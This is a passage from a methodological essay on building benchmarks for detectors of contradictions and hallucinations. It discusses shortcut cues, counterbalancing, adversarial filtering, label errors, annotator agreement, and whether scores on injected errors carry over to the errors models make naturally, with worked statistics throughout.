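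Complete-set scoring doesn't catch cues in the combination. For example, the negative-word rule solves every set built like the original Daniel table. More generally, Gardner and colleagues accept that contrast sets can show that a model has failed to learn a task but can't confirm that it has learned it, because nobody can write every relevant variation.

### Asking writers to avoid the cues

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried to remove the cues by giving the writers better instructions, without crossing stories and endings. They collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and compared two ways of getting wrong endings.

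In one method, a worker wrote both endings to a story, kept their lengths within two words of each other and tried to match their tone. In the other, a worker changed the story's original last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to make sense on its own, and the worker could not just add "not". A classifier given only the endings scored 70.9% for the first method and 69.5% for the second.

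After three people had checked every story with each ending, the ending-only classifier scored 64.4% on the finished test set, down from 71.5% on the original, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. It is unclear whether Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifier on the new endings. If they didn't, the endings could reveal more about the label than this score shows. The best system on the original test fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the ending-only classifier.

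Crossing would have removed the rest of the leak, but it would have required a second opening for each story. In one story, Ramona looks for a new job after her boss refuses her a raise. The right ending is that she is offered the new job at a higher salary, and the wrong one is that she no longer has any reason to change jobs. A second opening, in which her boss gives her the raise before she applies anywhere, would reverse the labels. Such an opening might be harder to write for a story whose wrong ending makes little sense in any context.

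### Matching style during generation

When a language model writes the false statements, the builder can tell it to imitate the true ones. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, automated this for three sets of conversations. A language model read batches of faithful replies, listed features of their style such as length and tone, and merged the lists into a few guidelines. A generator then followed these guidelines to write the hallucinated replies. This brought them 7% to 12% closer to the faithful ones, averaged over three measures of text distance.

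Style matching had a small effect on detection. Detectors trained and tested on replies without it averaged an F1 of 0.956, compared with 0.938 for replies with it. Each dataset had three hallucinated replies for every faithful one, and if the test sets kept that proportion, flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.857. The style-matched replies might have been harder because they had fewer cues or subtler errors. Statement-only baselines on both versions would measure more directly how well the cues predict the label.

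Detectors trained on one generator's style-matched replies averaged 0.846 on replies by other generators, so they probably still relied on features of that generator. Mixing training replies from several generators raised the average to 0.878. Style matching takes little effort and is worth doing, especially for cues that involve both parts, but it makes the label less predictable from cues by an unknown amount, whereas crossing removes all cues that lie in one part alone.

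### Filtering out the easy items

Adversarial filtering starts with a finished dataset and deletes the items that a simple classifier finds too easy. *WinoGrande* (2019), a benchmark of pronoun puzzles, introduced a version called AFLite. It represents each item as an embedding, trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data, and has each of them label the items it did not train on. Every item e gets a score:

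score(e) = (times a classifier labelled e correctly) / (times a classifier labelled e)

The version of AFLite in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) trains 20 logistic regressions and removes items that score above 0.8. An item's score is the share of the classifiers tested on it that label it correctly, so an item that 14 out of 16 classifiers got right would score 0.875 and be removed. Nobody has to identify the cue beforehand, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove items with cues that researchers had not identified.

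However, the filter tunes the dataset to the weaknesses of one model. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 items to train a single RoBERTa model, then took its embeddings from that model. The remaining items are hard for classifiers that use those embeddings, but they may still contain cues that another model represents more clearly. Gardner and colleagues kept models out of their editing process for this reason. Filtering also tends to retain mislabelled items, because the classifier has difficulty predicting their labels.

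These problems are serious for a benchmark meant to test linear probes. If the embeddings cover both the source and the ending, AFLite uses nearly the same method as the probe. It could delete contradictions that a probe detects without relying on shortcuts, which would make the probe look worse than other kinds of detector. Filtering on embeddings of the ending alone would avoid this. But in a counterbalanced set, a classifier that sees only the ending gives both copies the same label, which is correct for only one of them, so the filter could delete that copy and keep the other. A builder who wants both methods should filter the endings before crossing them, or delete only complete sets.

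Another option is to change how the detector learns. The symmetric FEVER paper gave more weight to training claims whose labels went against their give-away phrases. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the new pairs but fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on ordinary FEVER items. Asael and colleagues built a classifier that by design can't use the hypothesis alone. It was right on 71% of SNLI items, compared with 91% for an ordinary classifier, and it also did worse on the items where the hypothesis alone was misleading. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary items, and neither helps a builder who has no control over which detectors people will test.

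### Cues that come from the logic itself

All the cues so far come from how people or models write. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports others in puzzles that a program generated at random from fixed templates. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "If smart, evil", and a question, such as whether it follows that Alice is evil.

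The number of rules in a puzzle helps predict the answer. Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but can never undo a proof, so puzzles with more rules have more provable conclusions. In one large random sample, the answer was "yes" for 93% of the puzzles with 80 rules. This pattern comes from the logic of the puzzles, not from any writer's habits, so it would appear in any ordinary sample of them.

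The obvious remedy is to discard puzzles until "yes" and "no" are equally common for each number of rules. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the more common answer, the builder can keep all of the 1 − p with the other answer and an equal number of the rest. That is 2(1 − p) of the puzzles, so the builder has to generate this many times the number needed:

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

For puzzles with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5.5. If the rules also have a certain average length, p rises to 0.975 and k to 20. Fixing the number of rules at 58 as well raises p to 0.991 and k to 55.6. Each further feature makes the answer more predictable and balancing more demanding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can remove all such features together.

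Counterbalancing avoids part of this problem. The three features are all properties of the facts and rules, so asking one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" about each list would make them all useless as cues, even if nobody had identified them. But features of the list and question together would remain. The more rules lead to the conclusion being asked about, the more likely one of them applies. Similarly, the more facts in a story bear on an ending, the more chances there are for the ending to conflict with one. A builder can balance some of these features, but they arise partly from what it means for one statement to follow from others or contradict them.

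Such features can let a model do very well without learning the task. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on puzzles for which a program chose the facts and rules first and then worked out the answers. BERT was 95.5% accurate on new puzzles of this kind that needed six steps of reasoning, but 57.3% accurate on six-step puzzles for which the program had chosen the answers first and then found rules to fit. After training on both kinds, BERT did well on both, but its accuracy fell to 55.2% when a small change to the program gave the conclusions more alternative proofs. A detector trained on counterbalanced stories therefore needs a test on stories that are arranged differently, such as stories that later lift a constraint if no training story did.

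## Checking that each contradiction is real

A benchmark can be free of shortcut cues and still have wrong labels. O'Neill and colleagues call the ContraTales items "purely logical contradictions", but a man who has been bald for ten years may still have hair at the sides, and many bald men go to a barber to have it cut. Someone with a peanut allergy can eat a peanut butter sandwich by mistake. Readers accept these items as contradictions because they assume that a story mentions baldness or an allergy for a reason, so they choose the reading in which the story contradicts itself. A detector that allows for the other readings could be marked wrong for finding no contradiction.

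### One sentence that makes both true

A builder can test an item by trying to write one extra sentence that lets the source and the statement both be true. The sentence may add facts, but it may not retract anything in either text, because otherwise "The narrator was lying" would reconcile the source and statement in every item.

| Source | Statement | Sentence that makes both true |
|---|---|---|
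| Jack had been bald for 10 years. | Jack was going to the barber shop to get a haircut. | The hair at the sides still needed a trim every month. |
| Sarah was allergic to peanuts. | Sarah ate the PB&J sandwich her friend offered. | Her friend had told her it was almond butter. |
| Daniel can't swim. | Daniel swam laps to warm up before the race. | His doctor had forbidden it until his shoulder healed. |
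| Marta's husband died last spring. | Marta and her husband now open the bakery together. | Marta remarried in the autumn. |

None of the four items is a strict contradiction, but some can still qualify because the usual definition of contradiction is looser. Whether an item qualifies depends on how ordinary its extra sentence is. Jack's and Marta's extra sentences are ordinary, so the builder should repair or drop those items. Sarah's describes a rare accident, so her item can stay as a contradiction that depends on common knowledge. Daniel's works only if "can't" means "isn't allowed to", and changing the source to "Daniel never learned to swim" rules out that reading.

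The person who wrote the extra sentence is a poor judge of how natural it is. A second person can read the source, the extra sentence and the statement as one passage and say whether anything seems odd.

Repairing an item can make it a weaker test. "Jack did not have a single hair on his head" closes the loophole, but it also adds the word "hair" to the source, which is closer to "haircut" in the ending and may make the item easier for a detector that compares words. The repaired item also requires less everyday knowledge. A builder who wants to test that knowledge can keep both kinds of item and report their scores separately.

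People differ in how easily they think of such sentences. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), about an unsuccessful attempt to collect inference labels from online workers, attributes the disagreements to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. In those cases only one label is typically correct, and a vote is a bad way to choose it because one annotator who thinks of the hair at the sides can be right when four who don't are wrong.

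### Consistent endings that add details

The consistent half of a benchmark needs checking too, because a statement labeled consistent may add a detail that isn't in the source. In a different experiment, O'Neill and colleagues told a GPT-4.1 judge to count any information not found in an article as a hallucination. By that rule, all four of the consistent endings printed in their paper appear to be hallucinations. The endings mention scalp oil, a sandwich, swimmers and a restaurant, none of which are in the shortened stories.

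A detector that looks for lack of support would therefore flag both endings of every story. It would score no better than a rule that flags everything, even though its answers would be right by its own definition.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this ambiguity can matter, using 900 answers to quiz-style questions from three small models. A person labelled an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference answer or made a false specific claim, so true additions did not count. Language-model judges then labelled the same answers under two sets of instructions, one based on whether the reference supported the answer and one that distinguished missing information from contradiction.

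With the first instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers the person had accepted, and with the second it flagged 76. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 with the first and 54 with the second, so two strong judges applied the first instructions very differently. An entailment model with a threshold of 0.5 flagged 468. The short reference answers left out much more than a story does, but the same confusion can arise with any statement that adds a harmless detail.

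A story ending has to add something that the story doesn't already say. The builder can either define the consistent label as "compatible with the story" and tell every judge to use that definition, or require consistent statements to follow from the source, which is easier with news articles than with stories.

### What annotators see and answer

Annotators who know that an item is supposed to be a contradiction are more likely to find one. In FlawedFictions, annotators saw the proposed error with an explanation, which saved time but encouraged them to agree. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had two experts recheck items in shuffled order, without the original labels or the models' answers. In story benchmarks, each annotator should also get only one version of each story, because anyone who sees both endings can guess the labels by comparing them.

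The form can offer five answers:

- The statement follows from the source.
- It adds something, but fits the source.
- It is unlikely but possible.
- It cannot be true if the source is true.
- I can't tell, or the text doesn't make sense.

Anyone who chooses "unlikely but possible" writes a sentence that would allow both texts to be true. Anyone who chooses "cannot be true" copies the sentence in the source that the statement violates and explains the conflict. If the copied sentence isn't the intended constraint, the story may contain an accidental contradiction.

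In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) used a similar form to examine 261 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on apparently inconsistent passages. Their annotators copied the conflicting passages, completed the template "passage 1 states that …, however, passage 2 states that …", marked the conflict as explicit or implicit, and rated their own confidence. They confirmed only 130 of the tags. Each tag took about half an hour on average, partly because the annotators sometimes had to search an article's edit history for the reason for the tag. Even after this checking, Hou and colleagues removed 7 of the 55 items chosen for a later experiment because they were ambiguous.

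Builders should report how often annotators agreed before any discussion. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance agreement, which depends on how often each annotator uses each label. In a check of 120 answers for *HIVE* (2026), a hallucination detector, annotators agreed on 94.17% of the correct/incorrect labels. If chance agreement is 0.5, kappa is (0.9417 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.883, the value the paper reports. If both annotators had marked 90% of the answers correct, chance agreement would have been 0.82, and the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.68. Raw agreement and kappa are both worth reporting.

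Annotators usually agree less when the categories are finer. In the *HIVE* check, they agreed on the type of hallucination only 83% of the time. A builder using the five answers above should therefore also calculate agreement on the simpler question of whether the statement is a contradiction.

Benchmark builders should settle the rules for disputed items before annotation starts, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. The table gives one possible set of rules for intended contradictions.

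| Annotators' answers | Action |
|---|---|
| All choose "cannot be true" and copy the same sentence | Keep the item |
| All choose "cannot be true" but copy different sentences | Check for a second conflict in the source |
| One gives an ordinary sentence that makes both texts true | Repair or drop the item, whatever the others chose |
| They disagree for any other reason | Discuss it, and move it to a separate set if they still disagree |

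### Disagreement that more annotators don't settle

Some disputes reflect lasting differences in how people read. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair. Raters set a slider between −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false given the premise) and 50 (it is definitely true). After they removed unreliable raters and unclear pairs, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs left, with an average of 39 ratings each.

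If the disagreements were only noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted one curve to most of the ratings, then a mixture of several, and compared how well each predicted ten held-back ratings. One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of pairs, a second group of raters had a weight above 0.2 in the mixture. The mixtures generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single curve, so these groups did not result only from which raters happened to take part.

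In an exploratory experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they were given more context. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for two words, 0.41 for two sentences, and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. Most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group saw a contradiction and a smaller group still didn't. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the rise. Still, benchmark builders who ask people to judge whole stories should expect disagreement on some items.

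Majority voting hides disagreement among readers. If 70% of readers see a contradiction in an item, most of a three-person panel will label it a contradiction 78% of the time, but all three will do so only 34% of the time. Requiring unanimity removes most such items and keeps 94% of the items that 98% of readers accept.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski instead recommend testing whether models can predict the whole range of human answers. That makes sense for research on how people draw inferences, but a contradiction benchmark has a narrower purpose, so its builder can leave out items that divide readers.

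### Label errors in published benchmarks

Nahum and colleagues had four language models relabel 160 items from each of four datasets, and experts then settled every disagreement with the original labels. They found wrong labels on 6.2% of the items in PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, 8.1% in VitaminC, 16.9% in the summaries rated for Maynez and colleagues, and 21.2% in BEGIN, a dialogue dataset. VitaminC had label errors even though it is counterbalanced. Its estimate is rough because it comes from only 160 items, and Nahum and colleagues put the lower bound for the whole dataset at 4.4%.

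Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Human annotators inspected the 344 items on which at least one of four language models had disagreed with the label and three model-based checks had found that model's reasoning sound. They judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous, or 6.7% and 9.1% of the full collection. The models were clearly wrong on only the other 68. In the first round, the two annotators agreed on 52% of the inspected items.

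Both audits could miss an error whenever the models agreed with a wrong label, so the true error rates may be higher. Most of the items also test whether a source supports a claim, which can be harder to judge than whether the source contradicts it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human annotators confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, an automatic checker, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. These percentages cover only claims on which the annotators agreed with each other. A contradiction-only set might have fewer errors, but its builder would have to measure its error rate to know.

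Correcting labels can change how detectors rank. When Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items in their audit, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine models, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The audit's method may have contributed to these changes, because every correction moved a label towards a large language model's answer. The ranking excluded the four models that had flagged the items, but other large models may make similar judgements.

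### What 8% of wrong labels does to a score

If 8% of the labels in a two-label benchmark are wrong, a perfect detector scores 92%. More generally, if a detector is right about a share a of the items, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers items on which the detector and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. If 8% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.08), a detector with a true accuracy of 98% scores 90.3%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 83.6%. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 6.7.

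Assuming that detector errors are independent of label errors is often a mistake, because people and detectors can misread the same items. A detector with a true accuracy of 96% would score 88% if all its mistakes fell on correctly labelled items. If they all fell on mislabelled items, it would score 96%, four points above a perfect detector's 92%. This could happen if a probe trained on the benchmark learned the builder's mistakes, such as treating every haircut for a bald man as a contradiction. Once scores approach 92%, a lead of two or three points may come from matching the wrong labels.

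A small sample with no errors doesn't rule out this problem. When a check of n random items finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Proebsting and Poliak found no errors in 100 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 items with no errors.

### Why a model should not make the final selection

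Checking by hand is slow, so builders often use a model to discard doubtful items first. In FlawedFictions, annotators saw a story only if GPT-4o had recognised an error in it. This filter removes many failed edits, but it also removes real contradictions that the model can't find, which are the items that would make the benchmark hard.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 real contradictions and three judges that each find 800 of them. The builder keeps only the 800 that judge A finds. Judge B is closely related to A and misses 150 of the 200 items that A misses, while judge C's misses are independent of A's.

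| Judge | Found before filtering | Found among the 800 kept |
|---|---|---|
| A, used as the filter | 80% | 100% |
| B, related to A | 80% | 94% |
| C, unrelated to A | 80% | 80% |

The three judges are equally good at finding contradictions, but the filter has created a 20-point gap between A and C. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports a related bias in machine translation, where Gemini, GPT and Claude models all favoured their own output as judges, even when people had written the source texts. A builder could look for a filter less similar to the judges by comparing the probabilities that models assign to the same answer options, which is how *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures similarity.

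Model judges can also be unreliable at identifying contradictions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared five judges with human labels on 2,500 answers to questions about images. One judge, Hy3, which read only the text, had an F1 of 0.82 for unnecessary repetition but 0.57 for self-contradiction. Only about half of the contradictions it reported were real according to the human labels.

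Keeping only the items that models get wrong, as adversarial filtering does, raises the share of wrong labels. In a set of 2,000 items with 5% wrong labels, a detector that is right 90% of the time will disagree with the label on 190 correctly labelled items and 90 mislabelled ones. If the builder keeps only those 280 items, 32% of them will have wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this problem in image benchmarks. In one selection of images that earlier models had failed on, 48% of the errors made by 36 other models were on images with wrong labels.

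Models are better used to decide which items people should examine most closely. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark of questions about architecture, four models answered 2,200 candidate questions, and people reviewed the 1,013 that no more than two models got right. All four models had missed 147 of these, which could have been hard, ambiguous or invalid. A contradiction benchmark also needs people to check a random sample of the items on which all the models agree with the label, because the models may all have accepted the same false contradiction.

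## Whether scores carry over to errors models actually make

A contradiction can be real, correctly labelled and free of shortcut cues, but still unlike the errors models make without being asked to. How well a benchmark score predicts a detector's performance in ordinary use depends on how closely the injected errors resemble natural ones, and on how rare natural errors are.

### How often models contradict their sources

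RAGTruth's annotators marked errors in ordinary model output. They labelled each error as evident or subtle, and as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, which roughly correspond to contradictions and novel details. Baseless information was more common than conflicts, especially in question answering, so a detector that caught only contradictions would miss most of RAGTruth's errors.

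*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that three language models gave to questions about supplied documents. Annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The experiments merge "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one unfaithful class, which covers 35% of the answers. Chen and colleagues looked for errors by choosing questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so 35% isn't a natural rate. FaithBench, a set of summaries by ten language models, has the same limitation because its builders chose summaries on which existing detectors disagreed.

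AuthenHallu avoids this kind of selection by using real conversations between people and language models, and it reports errors in 31.4% of exchanges. But many of the conversations have no source text, so the figure also covers false claims about the world.

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2023) reported self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote. Mündler and colleagues had the model write a second sentence for the same place in a text and checked whether the two conflicted. The figure therefore measures conflicts between alternative sentences, only one of which a reader of the original text would have seen.

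The closest evidence for stories comes from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automated judge, o4-mini, extracts suspicious passages from each story, compares them in pairs and quotes the evidence for every conflict it reports. The table gives results for five of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column averages the rates of individual stories, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the other two columns.

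| Model | Words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 make the same number of errors per story only because GPT-4o's stories are so short. GPT-5 makes about a sixth as many errors per word. Someone collecting natural contradictions would have to read about 11 GPT-5 stories, or 100,000 words, to find one.

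The true rates could be lower still. Some of the benchmark's 19 error types, such as tone shifts and abandoned plot elements, are not contradictions. The judge may also report conflicts that people would reject. In FlawedFictions, annotators accepted only 12 of the 54 errors that two models had proposed in unedited stories. But the judge may also miss subtle contradictions, which would make the true rates higher.

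### From rule-based edits to trained detectors

Researchers have long used injected errors to train detectors as well as test them. For FactCC, Kryściński and colleagues (2019) took sentences from news articles and used rules to swap names, numbers and pronouns or to add a negation, then trained BERT to recognise the altered sentences. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared such edits with the errors in real summaries. The edits did not reflect the errors that models made on XSum, where summaries depart much further from the article's wording. A detector trained on a limited number of human-annotated summaries did better there than one trained on the edits.

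Chen and colleagues have newer evidence on how easy injected errors can be to detect. They ran several detectors on HaluEval, whose wrong answers ChatGPT wrote on request, and on the natural errors in TRIVIA+ and the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The fine-tuned detector is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model they trained separately on each dataset, and the judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt. Each cell gives F1, then AUROC. The scores for flagging every answer use the share of hallucinated answers implied by the published precision, recall and accuracy.

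| Detector | HaluEval (injected) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.78 |
| Language-model judge | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.83 | 0.69 / 0.77 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.35 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.80 |
| Flag everything | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.50 |

Every method has a lower F1 score on natural errors, which Chen and colleagues emphasise, but F1 is lower on RAGTruth partly because only about 18% of its test answers are hallucinated. By AUROC, the judge did as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval and only slightly worse on TRIVIA+. The model fine-tuned on labelled HaluEval answers had a near-perfect score on HaluEval but not on either natural set.

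This result would make sense if HaluEval's wrong answers contain shortcut cues, because training lets a detector learn them and a fixed prompt doesn't. But HaluEval also has more items to train on and much shorter sources, which could also explain the result. Chen and colleagues never tested the HaluEval-trained model on the natural errors, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer. Still, it suggests that when a probe has trained on the same kind of item as those in a set like ContraTales, its score on that set is a worse guide to ordinary use than the score of a judge that has never seen the set.

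### Trained on edited reviews, tested on real ones

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did measure whether scores carry over. They built their benchmark from human-written peer reviews of machine-learning papers, using the language model Qwen3-32B to rewrite sentences with specified errors, such as a wrong number or a result credited to the wrong method. Any claim about the reviewed paper that the paper does not support counts as an error, so the benchmark includes both contradictions and details the paper never mentions.

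A second call to the model checked that each new sentence differed in meaning from the old one. That check didn't use the paper, so a rewritten sentence that happened to be true would pass. Also, as in FlawedFictions, only the reviews with errors contain machine-edited sentences.

Lin and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-32B as a detector. It had an F1 of 0.90 on new reviews from NeurIPS 2024. To see whether it had learned the editing model's habits, they made new test sets with two other editing models. F1 was 0.88 for errors by Mistral-Small-3.1 and 0.92 for errors by Llama-3.3-70B. They conclude that the detector does not merely exploit stylistic quirks.

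The result rules out heavy reliance on quirks peculiar to Qwen, but not on quirks that all three editors share. A detector that recognised machine-written prose in a human review would do well on all three sets. A baseline that read the reviews without the papers could have tested this, but Lin and colleagues don't report one.

Their test on real reviews is better evidence, because no model had inserted errors into them. Two experts who had not seen any detector's output compared 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the papers and found errors in 20. The detectors then judged each review as a whole. Lin and colleagues had trained theirs only on edited reviews from a different conference, ICLR.

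| Detector | Reviews with errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on edited reviews | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on edited reviews | 16 | 264 | 6% |

Training on injected errors clearly reduced false alarms, by a quarter for the larger Qwen model and by almost a third for the smaller one. The evidence that it helped find more errors is weak, because the larger model found errors in only one more review than before and the smaller one in two more.

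Finding 20 out of 20 errors also leaves a detector's true recall uncertain. If its true recall is r and it finds each error independently, it has an r²⁰ chance of finding all 20. This is 2.5% when r is 0.83, so the usual 95% interval for recall runs from 83% to 100%. Claude's 17 out of 20 is not reliably worse. The difference in false alarms, 3 against 252, is far too large to be due to chance, and Claude had no training on the benchmark.

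These are errors in human-written reviews, so the experiment tests transfer to natural errors but not to errors that models make. In a separate check, experts looked at 200 passages that the trained detector had flagged in a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 errors, about nine of which contradict the paper under review. One review names the language model as Phi-3 when the paper used Phi-2, and another describes a quantity as minimised when the paper maximises it. The other two errors are claims broader than the paper supports. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the mix of error types among natural errors, and they include only errors that the detector flagged.

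### Why precision falls from 87% to 7%

When Lin and colleagues tested the same ICLR-trained detector on edited NeurIPS reviews, its precision was 87%. On the real reviews it was 7%, with 20 of its 272 flags correct. Most of the drop comes from the base rate, since about half of the edited test reviews contain an error, compared with 1.7% of the real reviews.

If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then:

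precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × (π / (1 − π))

The left side is the number of correct flags for each false alarm. In the edited set, r is 0.85 and f is about 0.13, so r / f is about 6.7. With equal numbers of faulty and sound reviews, the detector makes 6.7 correct flags for each false alarm, which gives the precision of 87%. At a base rate of 1.7%, the same detector would make about 0.12 correct flags for each false alarm, a precision of around 10%. The rest of the drop in precision comes from the higher false-alarm rate on the real reviews, which was 22%. For half of its flags to be correct at this base rate, a detector would need a recall 57 times its false-alarm rate.

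The formula also shows why precision on a balanced benchmark is of little use by itself. If a builder reports r and f, anyone who knows the base rate of their own texts can work out the precision for those texts. Because π affects all detectors equally, the detector with the higher r / f has the higher precision at any base rate.

But a small f is hard to measure. Claude's three false alarms give a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval that reaches about 0.8%. At 0.8%, Claude's precision would be about two thirds instead of 85%. Measuring f well enough to predict precision at low base rates takes thousands of faithful items, many more than most contradiction benchmarks have.

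A detector whose error rate looks tolerable on single sentences can also be useless on whole documents. The NeurIPS 2024 reviews in HalluPeer average about 27 sentences. If a detector judges each sentence separately and wrongly flags 1% of faithful ones, and if its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 24% of faultless reviews (1 − 0.99²⁷). On ContraTales, which scores single endings, a detector with an F1 of 0.75 can have a false-alarm rate of 25%. If that rate also held for ordinary sentences, the detector would flag almost every review. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share of reviews flagged would be lower.

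### Finding no difference is not showing equivalence

Finding no significant difference between injected and natural errors doesn't show that injected errors are good substitutes. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) explain why in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that check whether a paper's references are genuine. Its errors conflict with bibliographic databases instead of a given text, but it faces the same problem because it includes fabricated references from real papers as well as injected ones.

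Kim and colleagues compared the real and injected references on title length, number of authors and year, and found no significant difference for six of nine types of error. But they had only about 5 to 20 real references of each type, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Similarity on three surface features is also weak evidence that the errors themselves are alike. Kim and colleagues therefore call equivalence untested and say that establishing it would take an equivalence test on a much larger set of real references.

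An equivalence test puts the burden on the builder to show that the true difference in recall between injected and natural errors is smaller than a limit set in advance, such as 5 points. Suppose a detector catches 80% of a very large set of injected errors and 16 of 20 natural ones. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% margin of error on the natural errors is about 18 points either way. Even if the observed rates were identical, the builder would need at least 173 natural errors for the standard test to establish a difference of less than 5 points. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true rates are equal, the builder would need about 550.

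HALLMARK's altered references also differ from its references from real papers in how many fields are faulty, which the surface comparison could not show. Only 13% of the references made by altering a real one have several faulty fields, such as both the title and the authors, compared with 79% of those from real papers. References with several faults were easier to detect. A rule-based checker caught all of them and 75% of those with a single fault, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 95% and 88%, respectively.

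Injected errors can therefore be either harder or easier to detect than natural ones. GPT-5.1 caught 85% of the altered references, 89% of those from real papers and 66% of those that language models had made up on request. Kim and colleagues call detection "comparable" across the altered and made-up groups, but the 19-point gap is larger than the gap between many of the tools they rank. Similarly, a contradiction set with one isolated error per story could underrate a detector that is good at noticing when several details are wrong.

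### Seven requirements for a detection benchmark

Chen and colleagues propose seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have, and treat the first two in the table as essential. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the contradiction sets described earlier.

| Requirement | Contradiction-only sets |
|---|---|
| Errors from ordinary model output | Sets of injected errors fail this |
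| Human-verified test labels | FlawedFictions has them; the ContraTales paper describes no human check |
| Long sources that are hard to check | ContraTales openings have seven to ten sentences; FlawedFictionsLong goes up to 4,000 words |
| Training labels with realistic mistakes | Relevant only if detectors train on the set |
| Both contradictions and novel details | They fail this on purpose |
| Output from several language models | One model wrote the ContraTales endings, and one made the FlawedFictions edits |
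| Several domains | ContraDoc covers news, Wikipedia and stories; the other two cover only stories |

A test of one ability can acceptably fail the fifth requirement if a test of novel details accompanies it. The requirement for natural errors is harder to dismiss, but it conflicts with counterbalancing, which needs items written to specification. Natural output can also contain cues, as the *PARALLAX* result on HaluBench suggests.

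Natural errors are also harder to label. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and Chen and colleagues collected up to six judgements per sentence to compensate. Neither kind of set can provide both control and realism, so a builder needs a counterbalanced main set and a separate, smaller set of natural contradictions.

### Making the injected set more realistic

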